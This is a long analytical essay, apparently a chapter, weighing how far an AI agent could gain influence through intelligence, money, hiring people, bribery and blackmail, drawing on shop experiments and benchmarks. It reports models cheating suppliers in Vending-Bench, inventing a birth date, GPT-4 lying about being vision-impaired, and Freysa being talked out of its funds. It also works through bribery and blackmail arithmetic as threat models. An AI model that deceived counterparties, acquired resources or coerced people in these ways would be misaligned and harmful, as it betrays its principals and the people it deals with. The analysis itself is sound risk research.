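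The results for politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) found that Swedish members of parliament scored about 0.84 standard deviations above the average man on the intelligence test, and mayors 0.68. Candidates who won seats on local councils scored higher than candidates who lost. The researchers also compared politicians with their brothers to check whether family background explained the difference. The gap between elected politicians and their brothers was 70% as large as the gap between politicians and the general population, so family background doesn't explain most of the advantage.

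The same records allow a comparison with other professions. Both scores run from 1 to 9, and the average man gets a little over 5 on each.

| | Intelligence test | Leadership interview |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Academic economists | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 |
| Chief executives (250 or more employees) | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 |

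Economists score higher than the politicians who ignore their advice. Scores within politics also don't follow the order we would expect if intelligence alone determined influence, because many Swedes regard a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament. But the table does not show that doctors would make poor politicians. Most doctors have never run for office, and a person who enjoys surgery has little reason to go into politics.

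### Can a leader be too clever?

Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017), in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, measured the IQ of 379 middle managers, mostly from seven multinational companies, and asked the people around them to rate their leadership. The ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell.

Dean Simonton had predicted something like this in 1985, from two assumptions. People cannot follow a leader who is more than one standard deviation cleverer than they are, and anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. A leader's influence then depends on the share of the group who can follow minus the share who can criticize:

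- A leader half a standard deviation above the group's average has 38% who can follow and 31% who can criticize, a difference of 7 points.
- At 1.2 standard deviations the shares are 31% and 12%, a difference of 19 points.
- At 2 standard deviations they are 14% and 2%, a difference of 11 points.

The best IQ for a leader is about 1.2 standard deviations, or 18 points, above the group's average. The researchers estimated the average subordinate's IQ at about 106, so they predicted a peak near 124, and their result was statistically consistent with this.

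The study measured how people rated their managers, and a manager with poor ratings can still make good decisions. Antonakis and colleagues mention that the most intelligent American presidents tended to perform better in office but win election by narrower margins. The sample of 379 managers also probably included few with IQs far above 130, so the height of the peak is more certain than how steeply ratings fall beyond it.

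The more interesting weakness is the theory's assumption that a very clever leader cannot simplify explanations without seeming condescending to some listeners and crude to others. This is a real problem for a manager addressing forty people at once, but much less of one for software that can write each of them a different email. Without the assumption, extra intelligence never reduces influence in Simonton's model, although each gain adds less once the leader is cleverer than nearly everybody.

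There is better evidence that more ability keeps helping in intellectual work. Stewart-Williams's *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis* quotes research finding that, among adolescents in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning, differences in ability still predicted educational, occupational and creative achievements decades later. Together with the results for leaders, this suggests that the benefit of being exceptionally clever depends heavily on how much the task requires the agreement of less clever people.

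### Clever nations

The economist Garett Jones argues that intelligence matters much more for countries than for individuals. As Patel summarizes the claim, a person's IQ correlates only modestly with income, but a nation's average IQ correlates strongly with how well it does. Jones explains this by arguing that intelligent people benefit their neighbours. They save more, cooperate more readily and can work together on things like semiconductors, which no individual could make alone.

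The explanation is plausible, but the data are poor. Many of the national averages come from the psychologist Richard Lynn's collections. Critics object that some of the samples were tiny or unrepresentative, and that he estimated the averages of untested countries from their neighbours' figures. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since a rich country can afford the schools, food and medicine that raise test scores.

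The correlation between countries' average IQ and average income could be very high even if nobody's intelligence benefited anybody else. Luck strongly affects one person's income, but good and bad luck largely cancel out across ten million people. To establish a spillover, we would need to know that an extra point of national IQ raises incomes by more than an extra point of individual IQ does, and that the higher national IQ causes the increase.

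If Jones is right, a large group of capable AI systems could achieve far more than we would expect from what clever individuals have achieved. But the mechanism he describes depends on people trusting each other, paying their debts and sharing a legal system, and AI systems would need some equivalent.

### The cat and the tiger

In a 2016 talk, the programmer and essayist Maciej Cegłowski imagined Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into a carrier. Hawking could learn everything about how cats behave, but if the cat didn't want to go in, he could do nothing about it. Cegłowski added that Einstein, who had the use of his arms, would have had to rely on brute force, and that the cat might have resisted him quite well.

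The example shows that intelligence does not automatically give one creature control over another. It is less convincing as an argument about what a clever agent can do in a world full of people. Hawking could have asked an assistant to put the cat in the carrier, and it would have been done within minutes. He couldn't persuade the cat because cats don't understand arguments or want money. People do, so in some ways they are much easier to influence, though they are also better at working out what somebody is up to.

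People who worry about AI prefer to compare whole species. On this view, Cegłowski picked one small contest that the cat could win and left out all the others. A cat that escapes its carrier still lives in a house that humans built, and a human probably decided whether it would have kittens. Similarly, a tiger would win a fight with almost any unarmed person, but only a few thousand wild tigers are left, and they live where people allow them to.

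However, humans probably do not owe this dominance to individual brainpower. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that it comes mostly from culture, the knowledge and tools that people accumulate over generations and learn from each other. Without culture, clever people can be helpless. In 1861 the explorers Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior. They ate nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people lived on, but did not prepare it in the Yandruwandha way, which probably removed a harmful substance. Both men died. Their companion John King survived because the Yandruwandha took him in.

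Burke and Wills were no less intelligent than the people around them, but they lacked a recipe and were unlikely to work it out in time, however hard they thought. A lone human with no culture would fare badly against a tiger and would not be much better than a chimpanzee at feeding himself.

This weakens the argument from animals, but intelligence is still part of the explanation. Chimpanzees have had just as long to accumulate a culture, but have developed only simple techniques, such as cracking nuts with stones. In 2007 Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees and two-year-old children the same tests. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at problems involving space, quantities and causes, but far better at learning by watching someone else. The crucial human advantage may therefore have been the ability to learn from others, which is itself a kind of intelligence.

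Developers train AI systems on an enormous amount of human writing, so these systems start with a large part of human culture and would very likely know how to cook nardoo. But they don't initially have the parts of culture that exist outside writing, such as a village that will take in a starving stranger.

### From people to machines

All the studies of tests and careers compare people with other people, who are fairly similar. A correlation depends on how much people vary as well as on how much each extra point helps. If the correlation between intelligence and income is 0.25 in the whole population, it falls to about 0.09 among people with IQs above 130, even though an extra point is worth just as much to them. A researcher who studied only that group might conclude that intelligence was almost irrelevant to income. We may be underestimating the effect of intelligence in the same way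 if machines come to differ from us by much more than we differ from each other.

The correlation between intelligence and income among people is a poor guide to how much a far more intelligent mind would earn. IQ scores rank people against one another, and nobody has ever ranked ten standard deviations above average. Extending the correlation of 0.25 that far predicts an income two and a half standard deviations above average, which is higher than about 99.4% of people's and roughly what a successful dentist earns. This estimate is far too low if such a mind could invent things that nobody else could, and far too high if no bank would give it an account.

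Human careers probably understate what intelligence can do for a determined agent. Many intelligent people don't want to be rich or powerful, and those who do still have to sleep, see their children and choose one career at a time. An AI agent with the goal of making money need not have any competing interests. It could also run as many copies at once, which no human has been able to do.

But the same record may overstate how much intelligence would help software. A clever person usually also has a degree, a legal identity and a recognizable face, and some of the income associated with a high IQ comes from these. People who do well on one kind of mental test also usually do fairly well on others. An AI system's abilities need not go together in this way, as the models' weak results on METR's judgement tasks illustrate. Skill at mathematics is therefore a poorer guide to how well an AI system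 would negotiate than it is for a person, and even among people the correlation between intelligence and success in negotiation is only 0.07.

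## Money: earning it, holding it and turning it into action

An agent that negotiates badly can still get a lot done if it has money, because people will move a stranger's wardrobe at the going rate without being persuaded. But an AI agent can fail to earn money, lose control of it, or spend it without getting people to do what it wanted. A busker can fail in the same three ways. She may play all summer and earn almost nothing. If she has no bank account, she may leave her earnings with her brother, who spends them. Or she may pay a roofer who never comes back.

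### A fridge in an office

In spring 2025 Anthropic let an AI agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for paying. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 that the staff called Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through the office messaging system. Andon Labs, which tests AI systems by giving them businesses to run, refilled the fridge and, without Claudius knowing, also played the wholesaler.

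Claudius was good at finding suppliers but bad at nearly everything else that makes a shop profitable. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink, which cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. For a while it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge that had it for free. Employees talked it into discounts, and one of them started a fashion for tungsten cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Somebody pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when 99% of customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

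The shop did much better in its second phase. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) lists the changes. Claudius ran on newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5. It could see what it had paid for each item, keep records on customers and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions required it to research a product's price and delivery time before quoting either. It also opened branches in New York and London. Loss-making weeks mostly disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes a chart with heavy losses in April and May 2025 and a profit every week from October.

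Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite Cash. The two agents ran on the same model and had the same blind spots, which is a reason to doubt that a firm made of copies can supervise itself.

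It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from greater intelligence. Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the procedures at the same time, and rated the checklists among the most useful changes. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made tungsten much easier to sell at a profit. Customers had also grown tired of pestering Claudius for deals, so they put less pressure on the shop in the autumn than in the spring.

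The agents did worse with new customers. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that when *Wall Street Journal* reporters got their own kiosk with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI agents running it bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and went broke. At Anthropic, an employee proposed a contract to fix the price of onions months in advance, and both agents were enthusiastic until someone told them that American law has banned onion futures since 1958.

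AI agents quickly got better at running small businesses. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that none of the company's agents had made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from its staff. By June 2026, its co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that humans could run a vending machine much better than an agent, as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026). Petersson sells this technology and so has reason to be optimistic, but he was less optimistic about larger businesses. When about 25 journalists sent one of his agents requests at the same time, it lost track of orders, recorded purchases it had not made, and bought everything in a rush the night before the deadline.

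### Simulated companies

A simulation lets researchers compare models under the same conditions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) simulates a vending business, partly to measure whether AI models can acquire capital, as they would need to in many scenarios of dangerous AI. Two of the models tested usually made a profit, but every model failed in some runs, for example because it misunderstood a delivery schedule and never recovered.

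Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a harder version. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It pays $2 a day for its vending machine's location, looks for suppliers and bargains with them by email. Some suppliers overcharge, some offer one thing and deliver another, and reliable ones may go out of business. The model's score is its final bank balance. The table combines the leaderboard with later results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

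| Model | Average final balance (simulated) | Compared with the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times as much |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times as much |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times as much |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times as much |

The best model turned $500 into $15,515 in a simulated year, which mostly reflects a generous simulation rather than a superhuman talent for business. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* gives Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy would reach about $63,000, four times as much. The top score has risen by about $822 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five years to reach $63,000. Both figures are shaky, because the $63,000 is only an estimate and the five years assumes that the score keeps rising at the same rate.

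The balances also leave out the cost of running the models. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens over the year. At, say, $10 per million, that would cost $600 to $1,000, more than the business started with.

Some of the profit came from cheating. Opus 5.5 invented past prices to use in bargaining, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid that suppliers had sent some orders twice. A real wholesaler who noticed would stop delivering and might sue, so these methods could earn less outside the simulation.

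Results are worse when the simulated business is more complicated. Researchers at Princeton gave AI agents 500 days to run a fictional software company with $1 million in the bank and customers whose satisfaction the agents could not see directly. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that most models went bankrupt and that a simple set of fixed rules, with no AI, beat nearly all of them. Unlike most programming tests, the simulation made agents spend money weeks before they could tell whether it had been worth it, as real businesses normally do.

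### Real customers

In late November 2026 Andon Labs tried the experiment with real money and three of the strongest public models, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Each model invented and started five online businesses, with $1,000 for each. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* reports that one business sold energy-code reports to builders, another sold same-day funeral programmes, and ten of the fifteen sold nothing.

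*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all fifteen businesses had lost money by the end. Together they made twelve sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent almost nothing. It made no sales, and it took the rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away people who wanted to pay.

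Claude Fable 5.2 made eleven of the twelve sales and lost an average of $203 per business, mostly on advertising. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same clicks would have brought in about $1,640 instead of $698 and cut its total loss from $1,013 to about $70, ignoring the cost of filling the extra orders. Three days is very little time for a new business, and many human founders would have lost money too. Andon Labs did not give the same $1,000 and 77 hours to a group of people, so we can't know from this test whether the models did worse than people would have.

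### Freelance work

An agent could also earn money by doing jobs for other people, without inventing a product. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released in October 2025, measures how much of this work agents can do. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, architectural drawings and video games. The typical project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Human judges compared the agent's files with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

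Manus, the best agent of the time, passed on 2.5% of the projects. Much of the failed work was poor, and a good deal was incomplete, such as a video that stopped early. These agents are more than a year out of date, and agents have since improved a great deal on long tasks, so 2.5% is better treated as a starting point than as an estimate for the end of 2026.

An agent that passed every project in the index would still not be sure of an income, because the index supplies the work and leaves out jobs that require discussion with the client. A freelancer also has to find clients, convince them and get them to pay, which takes different skills from doing the work. Tally, an AI agent that writes a public diary of its business, had trouble with selling for two weeks. *Week 2 of an AI-run business* (Tally, 2026) reports that the agent completed all 28 of the week's scheduled work sessions, built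 two packs of visual effects for video games, and earned nothing. This is only one example, from a tiny business.

Agents can earn some money, and they are getting better at it. But the evidence up to December 2026 does not support the claim that a very capable model will soon turn a small sum into a large one on its own. The same generation of models that solves famous problems in mathematics could not sell enough funeral programmes to cover its advertising costs. Crime, including extortion, might earn more, but these tests cover only ordinary business.

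### Whose name is on the account

A legal person is anything that the law allows to own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are both legal persons, so a legal person doesn't need a body or a mind. AI systems are not legal persons, and a 2024 Utah law forbids the state's government to recognize them as such. When an agent "has" a bank account or a lease, a human or company legally holds it and the agent has permission to use it.

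Software can still make deals. American law has long accepted that a computer program can form a contract without a human looking at it, as long as the program's action is attributable to the person the contract binds. The same principle makes the owner responsible for the program's mistakes. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

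Such permission can be very broad, but whoever holds the account can withdraw it. In Project Vend, Anthropic did not let Claudius pay for things online, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. For the fifteen online businesses, Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and debit cards through its own platform. If the owner cancels the card, the agent loses access to the money, however intelligent it is.

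Ordinary sign-up forms cause trouble well before that. GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses and asked for human help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false date of birth, and Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. Neon got further on its own than the others, but a website can close an account opened with a false date of birth. Two of the ideas Tally looked into needed its owner to set up an account, which the owner never did.

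Andon Labs runs a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. Swedes sign contracts and deal with the authorities through BankID, an electronic identity tied to a person's national number. Mona could not get a BankID and had to look for workarounds, according to ynet's *הסיוט הגדול הגיע*, an Israeli report on the two shops. Greater intelligence would not give Mona a national number, though it might help Mona find a person who has one.

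The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that in some American states a person could set up a limited liability company, write into its rules that it must do whatever a certain program decides, and then resign, leaving the company with no human members. The program would in effect control a legal person without being one. It is uncertain whether a court would allow this. Even if one did, the company would need a bank account, and banks ask who owns or controls the companies they serve.

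### Money without a bank

A cryptocurrency wallet works without a bank. It is essentially a secret number, called a private key, and anyone who knows the key can send the money without giving a name or date of birth. An AI agent can therefore hold and spend cryptocurrency much as a person can, even though no bank would accept it as a customer.

But the key has to be stored somewhere, usually on a computer that a human owns, and whoever can read the computer's memory can take the money. The issuers of several popular digital dollars can freeze them. An agent that wants to pay a plumber in ordinary money generally has to go through an exchange that checks identity. The wallet also gives the agent no way to enforce a deal. If the agent sends cryptocurrency for a van that never arrives, it can't sue, and nobody can reverse the payment.

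People can also persuade an agent to give up its money, as they persuaded Claudius to give up its tungsten. In November 2024 an online game put an AI agent called Freysa in charge of a wallet and told it never to send the money to anyone. Players paid a fee for each attempt to persuade it, and the fees went into the prize. After 481 failed attempts, a player convinced Freysa that the command for sending money out was the one for receiving it, and won about $47,000. Freysa had resisted more than 99.7% of the attempts, but one success was enough to empty the wallet.

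### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal, the best-known "rich AI", shows that an agent's wealth can grow quickly even though the agent may have little control over it. Truth Terminal is a chatbot that the New Zealand artist and researcher Andy Ayrey connected to an account on X in 2024. It posted crude jokes, invented a religion based on an old internet meme, and asked for money. That July, the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in bitcoin.

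In October a stranger created a cryptocurrency named after the meme and sent some of it to a wallet associated with the bot. Truth Terminal promoted the coin to its followers. The coins in circulation were briefly worth more than $1 billion in total, and the bot's share was worth millions.

This is a case of turning attention into money within months, but it is poor evidence of skill. People released thousands of joke coins in the same period and nearly all became worthless, so we would expect one or two spectacular successes even if every bot had posted at random. It also helped that a famous investor had publicized the bot.

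Ayrey controlled the wallet, chose which of Truth Terminal's posts went out, and began creating an organization to hold its property. The bot could say it wanted to buy a forest, but it needed his agreement to buy one. Its money gave it power only as far as Ayrey let it decide how the money was used.

### Hiring somebody

In 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, testers from the group that later became METR tested whether the model could get a human to help it solve a CAPTCHA, a picture puzzle that websites use to keep out software. A worker from TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, jokingly asked whether the customer was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

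A tester suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model, which could not use a browser. People often leave this out and say that the AI hired and deceived a man on its own initiative. The episode did show that a stranger will do a small job for software without asking many questions.

By 2026 agents could hire people themselves. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February, lets people list their skills and hourly rates so that AI agents can book them for physical jobs, such as collecting a parcel. In its first weeks far more people offered to work than there were jobs, and a *Wired* reporter who signed up found mainly publicity errands for AI companies. A lack of willing people therefore doesn't seem to be the obstacle, and an agent with money and a small, clear task can probably find someone to do it.

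### A shop with two employees

Andon Market in San Francisco tests whether an agent can get people to work for it month after month. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders of Andon Labs say they signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Luna's instructions were to open a shop and make a profit.

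Luna turned some of the money into action effectively. *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes how it found decorators on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone, paid them and left a review. Luna also advertised for shop staff, interviewed applicants by phone, sometimes for as little as five minutes, and hired two full-time workers. It did not always mention that it was an AI, on the grounds that doing so would put good applicants off.

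Some of the spending was less successful. The Next Web reports that Luna chose a painter who turned out to be in Afghanistan, and ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom, 999 of which ended up on sale in the shop. Two doctors who tried to buy a pair of mugs exchanged emails with Luna for about two weeks, and the mugs arrived broken.

The workers' contracts are with Andon Labs, which guarantees their pay. This protects them from an AI's bad decisions, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because anyone who takes a job at Andon Market is trusting a registered company with human founders. We do not know how many people would have accepted the same job from Luna alone, with no one to complain to if they weren't paid.

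The shop's finances have steadily got worse. In April 2026 it was about $13,000 down, and Luna calculated that it needed about $500 a day to break even. Rent alone is about $250 a day. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), citing the news site SFGate's account of its visit, reports that by September the original $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000 and sales were far below the cost of running the AI. At that rate, the remaining money would run out in less than eight months, long before the lease ends. The Stockholm café began even worse, spending about $38,000 in its first months against $9,000 in sales. ynet reports that Mona became more careful after Andon Labs moved it to a different model.

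Andon Labs never expected the shop to make a profit, and new shops often lose money. Luna spent money to open a real shop with stock and human staff. The shop could keep operating at a loss only because someone else had provided the money and was willing to lose it.

### Paying for work that you cannot inspect

A customer who pays a garage to replace a brake pipe usually can't tell whether the mechanic has done it. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The principal pays the agent to do work, but the agent knows more about the work and may prefer to do less of it. When an AI system hires a human, the AI system is the principal and the human is the agent.

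A little arithmetic shows why inspection matters. Suppose a job pays w, and doing it properly costs the worker an effort worth c. The payer checks with probability p, and refuses to pay if the work is missing. An honest job leaves the worker with w − c. Skipping it brings in an average of (1 − p) × w. A worker who cares only about money will therefore do the job only if:

p × w ≥ c

If a worker values the effort of a job at $30 and the payer checks three jobs in ten, the job has to pay at least $100 to deter cheating. The minimum rises to $300 if the payer can check only one job in ten, and to $3,000 at one in a hundred. If the payer can never check, no payment is enough. Most people are more honest than this calculation assumes, and odd-job websites help by holding back payment and publishing ratings. But the calculation shows why someone who can inspect the work in person can get more done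 with the same money.

An AI agent can't easily check in person on someone it has hired. It can ask for photographs, watch through cameras or pay a second person to check on the first, though the second person then needs checking too. In the vending simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing on what it was buying, and the supplier turned out to have gone out of business.

Luna had a different problem with a worker in San Francisco, who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. SFGate added that the worker also left the shop unattended and charged snacks to its card. Luna had security cameras, had written an attendance policy and had issued warnings, but it then forgot the policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. The threat to stop paying had no force because Luna did not act on what it could see.

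The other clerk, Felix Carson, also ignores some of Luna's instructions, but to the shop's benefit. When Luna sends him to check something in the back room, he sometimes stays at the counter so the shop isn't left empty. Luna has also repeatedly asked him to pick up a loose coaster that is really the cover of an electrical socket in the floor. Slashdot quotes him as saying it is almost as if he runs the shop and an AI has a checklist. If an experiment measures only the shop's results, a worker with this much good sense makes a poor AI manager look better than it is.

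Even thorough inspection has limits. The economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia, where officials tended to bill for more sand and gravel than they used. His engineers dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the materials should have cost. On average, more than a quarter of the money was missing. In some villages, the government announced in advance that it would audit the project, which raised the chance of an audit from about 4% to a certainty. The missing share fell by about eight percentage points, a large improvement, but roughly a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for. An AI agent would not have the police and courts that backed the government's auditors.

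### What money buys in an election

Elections are a good test of how far money can go, because nobody sells a win at a set price. Candidates who spend more usually win, but this is weak evidence that the money wins votes, because donors like to back a likely winner and a strong candidate attracts both donations and votes.

The economist Steven Levitt separated the effect of spending from that of candidates' personal qualities by studying elections to the US House of Representatives in which the same two people ran against each other more than once. Their qualities stayed much the same from one contest to the next, while their spending changed. In a 1994 paper, Levitt concluded that an extra $100,000, in 1990 money, raised a candidate's share of the vote by about a third of a percentage point. That could decide a very close race but would not change the result of most.

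Other researchers have found that spending matters more. In a 1998 study of Senate elections, Alan Gerber used differences such as challengers' personal wealth, which affects how much they spend, and found a considerably larger effect. His method assumes that wealth influences voters only through spending, which is debatable. Money also seems to matter more for an unknown challenger than for a well-known senator. Campaign spending does have some effect, since a candidate with no money at all will probably remain unknown.

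Michael Bloomberg spent more than $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 race for the Democratic presidential nomination. The money paid for staff, data and constant television advertising, but voters were still free to prefer somebody else, and the only contest he won was in American Samoa.

An AI agent with a fortune would face the same difficulty and others. It can't stand for office itself, so it would have to back a person, who might take the help and then do as he pleased. Its opponents would also spend more once they noticed its spending. Money is much more useful for buying things that many people are willing to sell, such as advertising space, than for securing an outcome that depends on millions of separate decisions.

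### Bribery

A bribe is an attempt to buy something that is not supposed to be for sale. It can be worth far more than it costs, because an official may control a contract worth a thousand times his salary. To an agent with money but no authority, bribery looks like a quick way to use someone else's authority, and Müller and Cannon's imaginary Go program resorts to it.

Bribery is also a principal-agent problem in which the payer can't sue, so an official who takes the money and does nothing has little to fear from the payer. The usual solution is to pay in instalments, which gives the official a reason to keep cooperating only as long as he expects more money. An anonymous wallet makes it easier to pay, but it also gives the official less reason to trust that the payments will continue.

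The risk of exposure grows with every person who knows about a scheme. If each bribed official has a 2% chance of talking, and they decide independently, the chance that somebody talks rises to about 87% when the scheme needs a hundred officials. An AI agent could make all hundred offers in one afternoon, but that would not reduce the risk.

Bribery in Peru in the 1990s is unusually well documented because the man paying the bribes kept records. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under President Alberto Fujimori, paid judges, politicians and the owners of television channels, got many of them to sign receipts, and filmed the meetings. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido later used these records to compare the bribes, and found that a typical television owner received about a hundred times as much as a politician. They argue that Montesinos needed only a majority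 in Congress, so he could replace a greedy politician with a cheaper one, but any single channel could expose the whole arrangement, so he had to pay its owner more.

Montesinos had advantages that a well-funded AI agent would lack: the state's money, a secret police force and films that would ruin the people he had paid. His scheme still failed in September 2000, when a small cable channel he had not bribed aired one of his own tapes, which showed him handing cash to a congressman. Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

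## Blackmail and other threats: when they work and what AI models have done

Montesinos could also use his films to threaten the people he had paid. To an agent without money, a threat looks more practical than a bribe, because a bribe costs money every time it works and a successful threat can cost nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling noticed that a person who makes a promise has to keep it if it succeeds, while a person who makes a threat has to carry it out or visibly back down if it fails.

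### Offers and threats

A man who wants a woman's old bicycle might say he will give her £200 for it, or that he will break her windows if she doesn't hand it over. In a 1969 essay, the philosopher Robert Nozick distinguished such proposals by comparing them with a baseline, roughly what would have happened if nobody had approached her. If she turns down the £200, she is no worse off than she would have been, but if she refuses the second proposal, she is worse off because her windows are broken.

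The baseline can be hard to identify. In Nozick's example, a slave owner beats a slave every morning, and one day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in exchange for a favour. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to behave. Blackmail raises a similar difficulty. Suppose a gossip columnist is about to print that a politician is having an affair, and proposes to drop the story for £5,000. The politician may be better off paying than having the story printed. But he would have been better off if the columnist had never taken an interest in him, and by that baseline the proposal is a threat.

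The difference matters to an agent that needs people's help for more than a short time. A good offer leaves people hoping for another, while a threat gives them a reason to hide, call the police or take revenge.

### What silence is worth

Suppose a blackmailer has photographs of a man and wants money to keep them private. How much the man should be willing to pay depends on three numbers:

- h is the harm he would suffer if the photographs came out, measured in money.
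- q is the chance that they come out if he refuses.
- r is the chance that they come out even if he pays.

Refusing costs him q × h on average. Paying a sum P costs him P, plus r × h because the photographs may still come out. Paying is therefore better only if:

P < (q − r) × h

If h is $100,000, q is 0.8 and r is 0.3, he should pay at most $50,000. This is much less than the harm because paying only reduces the risk.

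The blackmailer can also keep a copy and come back. Suppose there is a 30% chance after each payment that the photographs come out anyway. The more often the man has to pay, the higher r becomes, and the less all the payments together are worth to him:

| Number of payments | Chance that the photographs come out anyway (r) | Most that all the payments are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | $50,000 |
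| 2 | 51% | $29,000 |
| 3 | 66% | $14,300 |
| 4 | 76% | $4,000 |
| 5 | 83% | Nothing |

A man who foresaw five demands would refuse the first, even if each was for a dollar. Real victims are often too frightened to think that far ahead, so they may pay far more than he would.

The man can also improve his position before he answers. Going to the police might cut q from 0.8 to 0.4, and telling his wife himself might reduce the remaining harm to $20,000. Either step alone would make silence worth only $10,000 to him. A blackmailer therefore usually insists on secrecy and a quick answer.

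The figure of 0.8 for q may be too high. Once the man has refused, publishing the photographs earns the blackmailer nothing, uses up the blackmailer's only leverage, and gives the police more evidence. A spiteful blackmailer might publish anyway, and so might one who wants future victims to take the next threat seriously. Criminal gangs that steal companies' data often run public websites where they post the files of those who refuse. A lone blackmailer who works in secret has no such audience. Schelling's answer to this problem was commitment, which means arranging in advance to make backing down impossible. It works only if the victim knows about the arrangement and believes in it.

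### How often threats succeed

Governments threaten each other fairly openly, which makes their threats easier to count than blackmailers'. The political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied about 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded something from another under threat of force. They counted a threat as successful only if the other state gave in without a serious fight. States without nuclear weapons succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 20% for states that had them.

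So the ability to do enormous harm is not enough to make a threat work. A nuclear threat over a small dispute is hard to believe, which keeps q low. Sechser has also argued that weak states often resist much stronger ones because they expect giving in to lead to further demands. But the figures probably understate how much states gain from being frightening. A government that expects to give in if threatened may do so before anyone threatens it, so its concession isn't counted.

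Companies have become less willing to pay criminals who hold their data to ransom. Coveware, which negotiates with these criminals for victims, reported that 85% of its clients paid in early 2019 and 23% in the third quarter of 2025. The rate was 19% when the criminals had stolen data without also locking the victim out of it. This fits the calculation well, because a company can test a key that unlocks its files but can't check that a thief has destroyed every copy, so r stays high.

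Threats can be profitable even when almost everyone ignores them. For years, criminals have sent emails falsely claiming to have filmed the recipient watching pornography. Masarah Paquet-Clouston and colleagues examined 4.3 million of these emails in 2019 and traced payments of at least $1.3 million over eleven months. The senders typically asked for several hundred dollars or more, so only a tiny fraction of recipients can have paid. That success rate is enough for an agent that only wants money, but not for one that needs a particular engineer to leave a particular server running.

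### Never giving in

Some people and governments try to discourage threats by refusing to give in to any. Since 1991, for example, Italian law has allowed courts to freeze the assets of a kidnapped person's family so that they cannot pay a ransom. Kidnapping for ransom became much rarer in Italy in the following years, although the police had also got better at catching kidnappers and some families may have stopped reporting kidnappings.

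Such a policy can be sensible even if refusing costs more than paying once a threat has been made. Suppose the blackmailer with the photographs asks for $40,000. Paying would cost the man $70,000 on average, including the remaining risk, and refusing would cost him $80,000, so he should pay. Now suppose the blackmailer threatens only people he predicts will pay, and his predictions are right nine times out of ten. A man who would pay is then threatened 90% of the time and loses $63,000 on average, while a man who would refuse is threatened 10% of the time and loses $8,000 on average.

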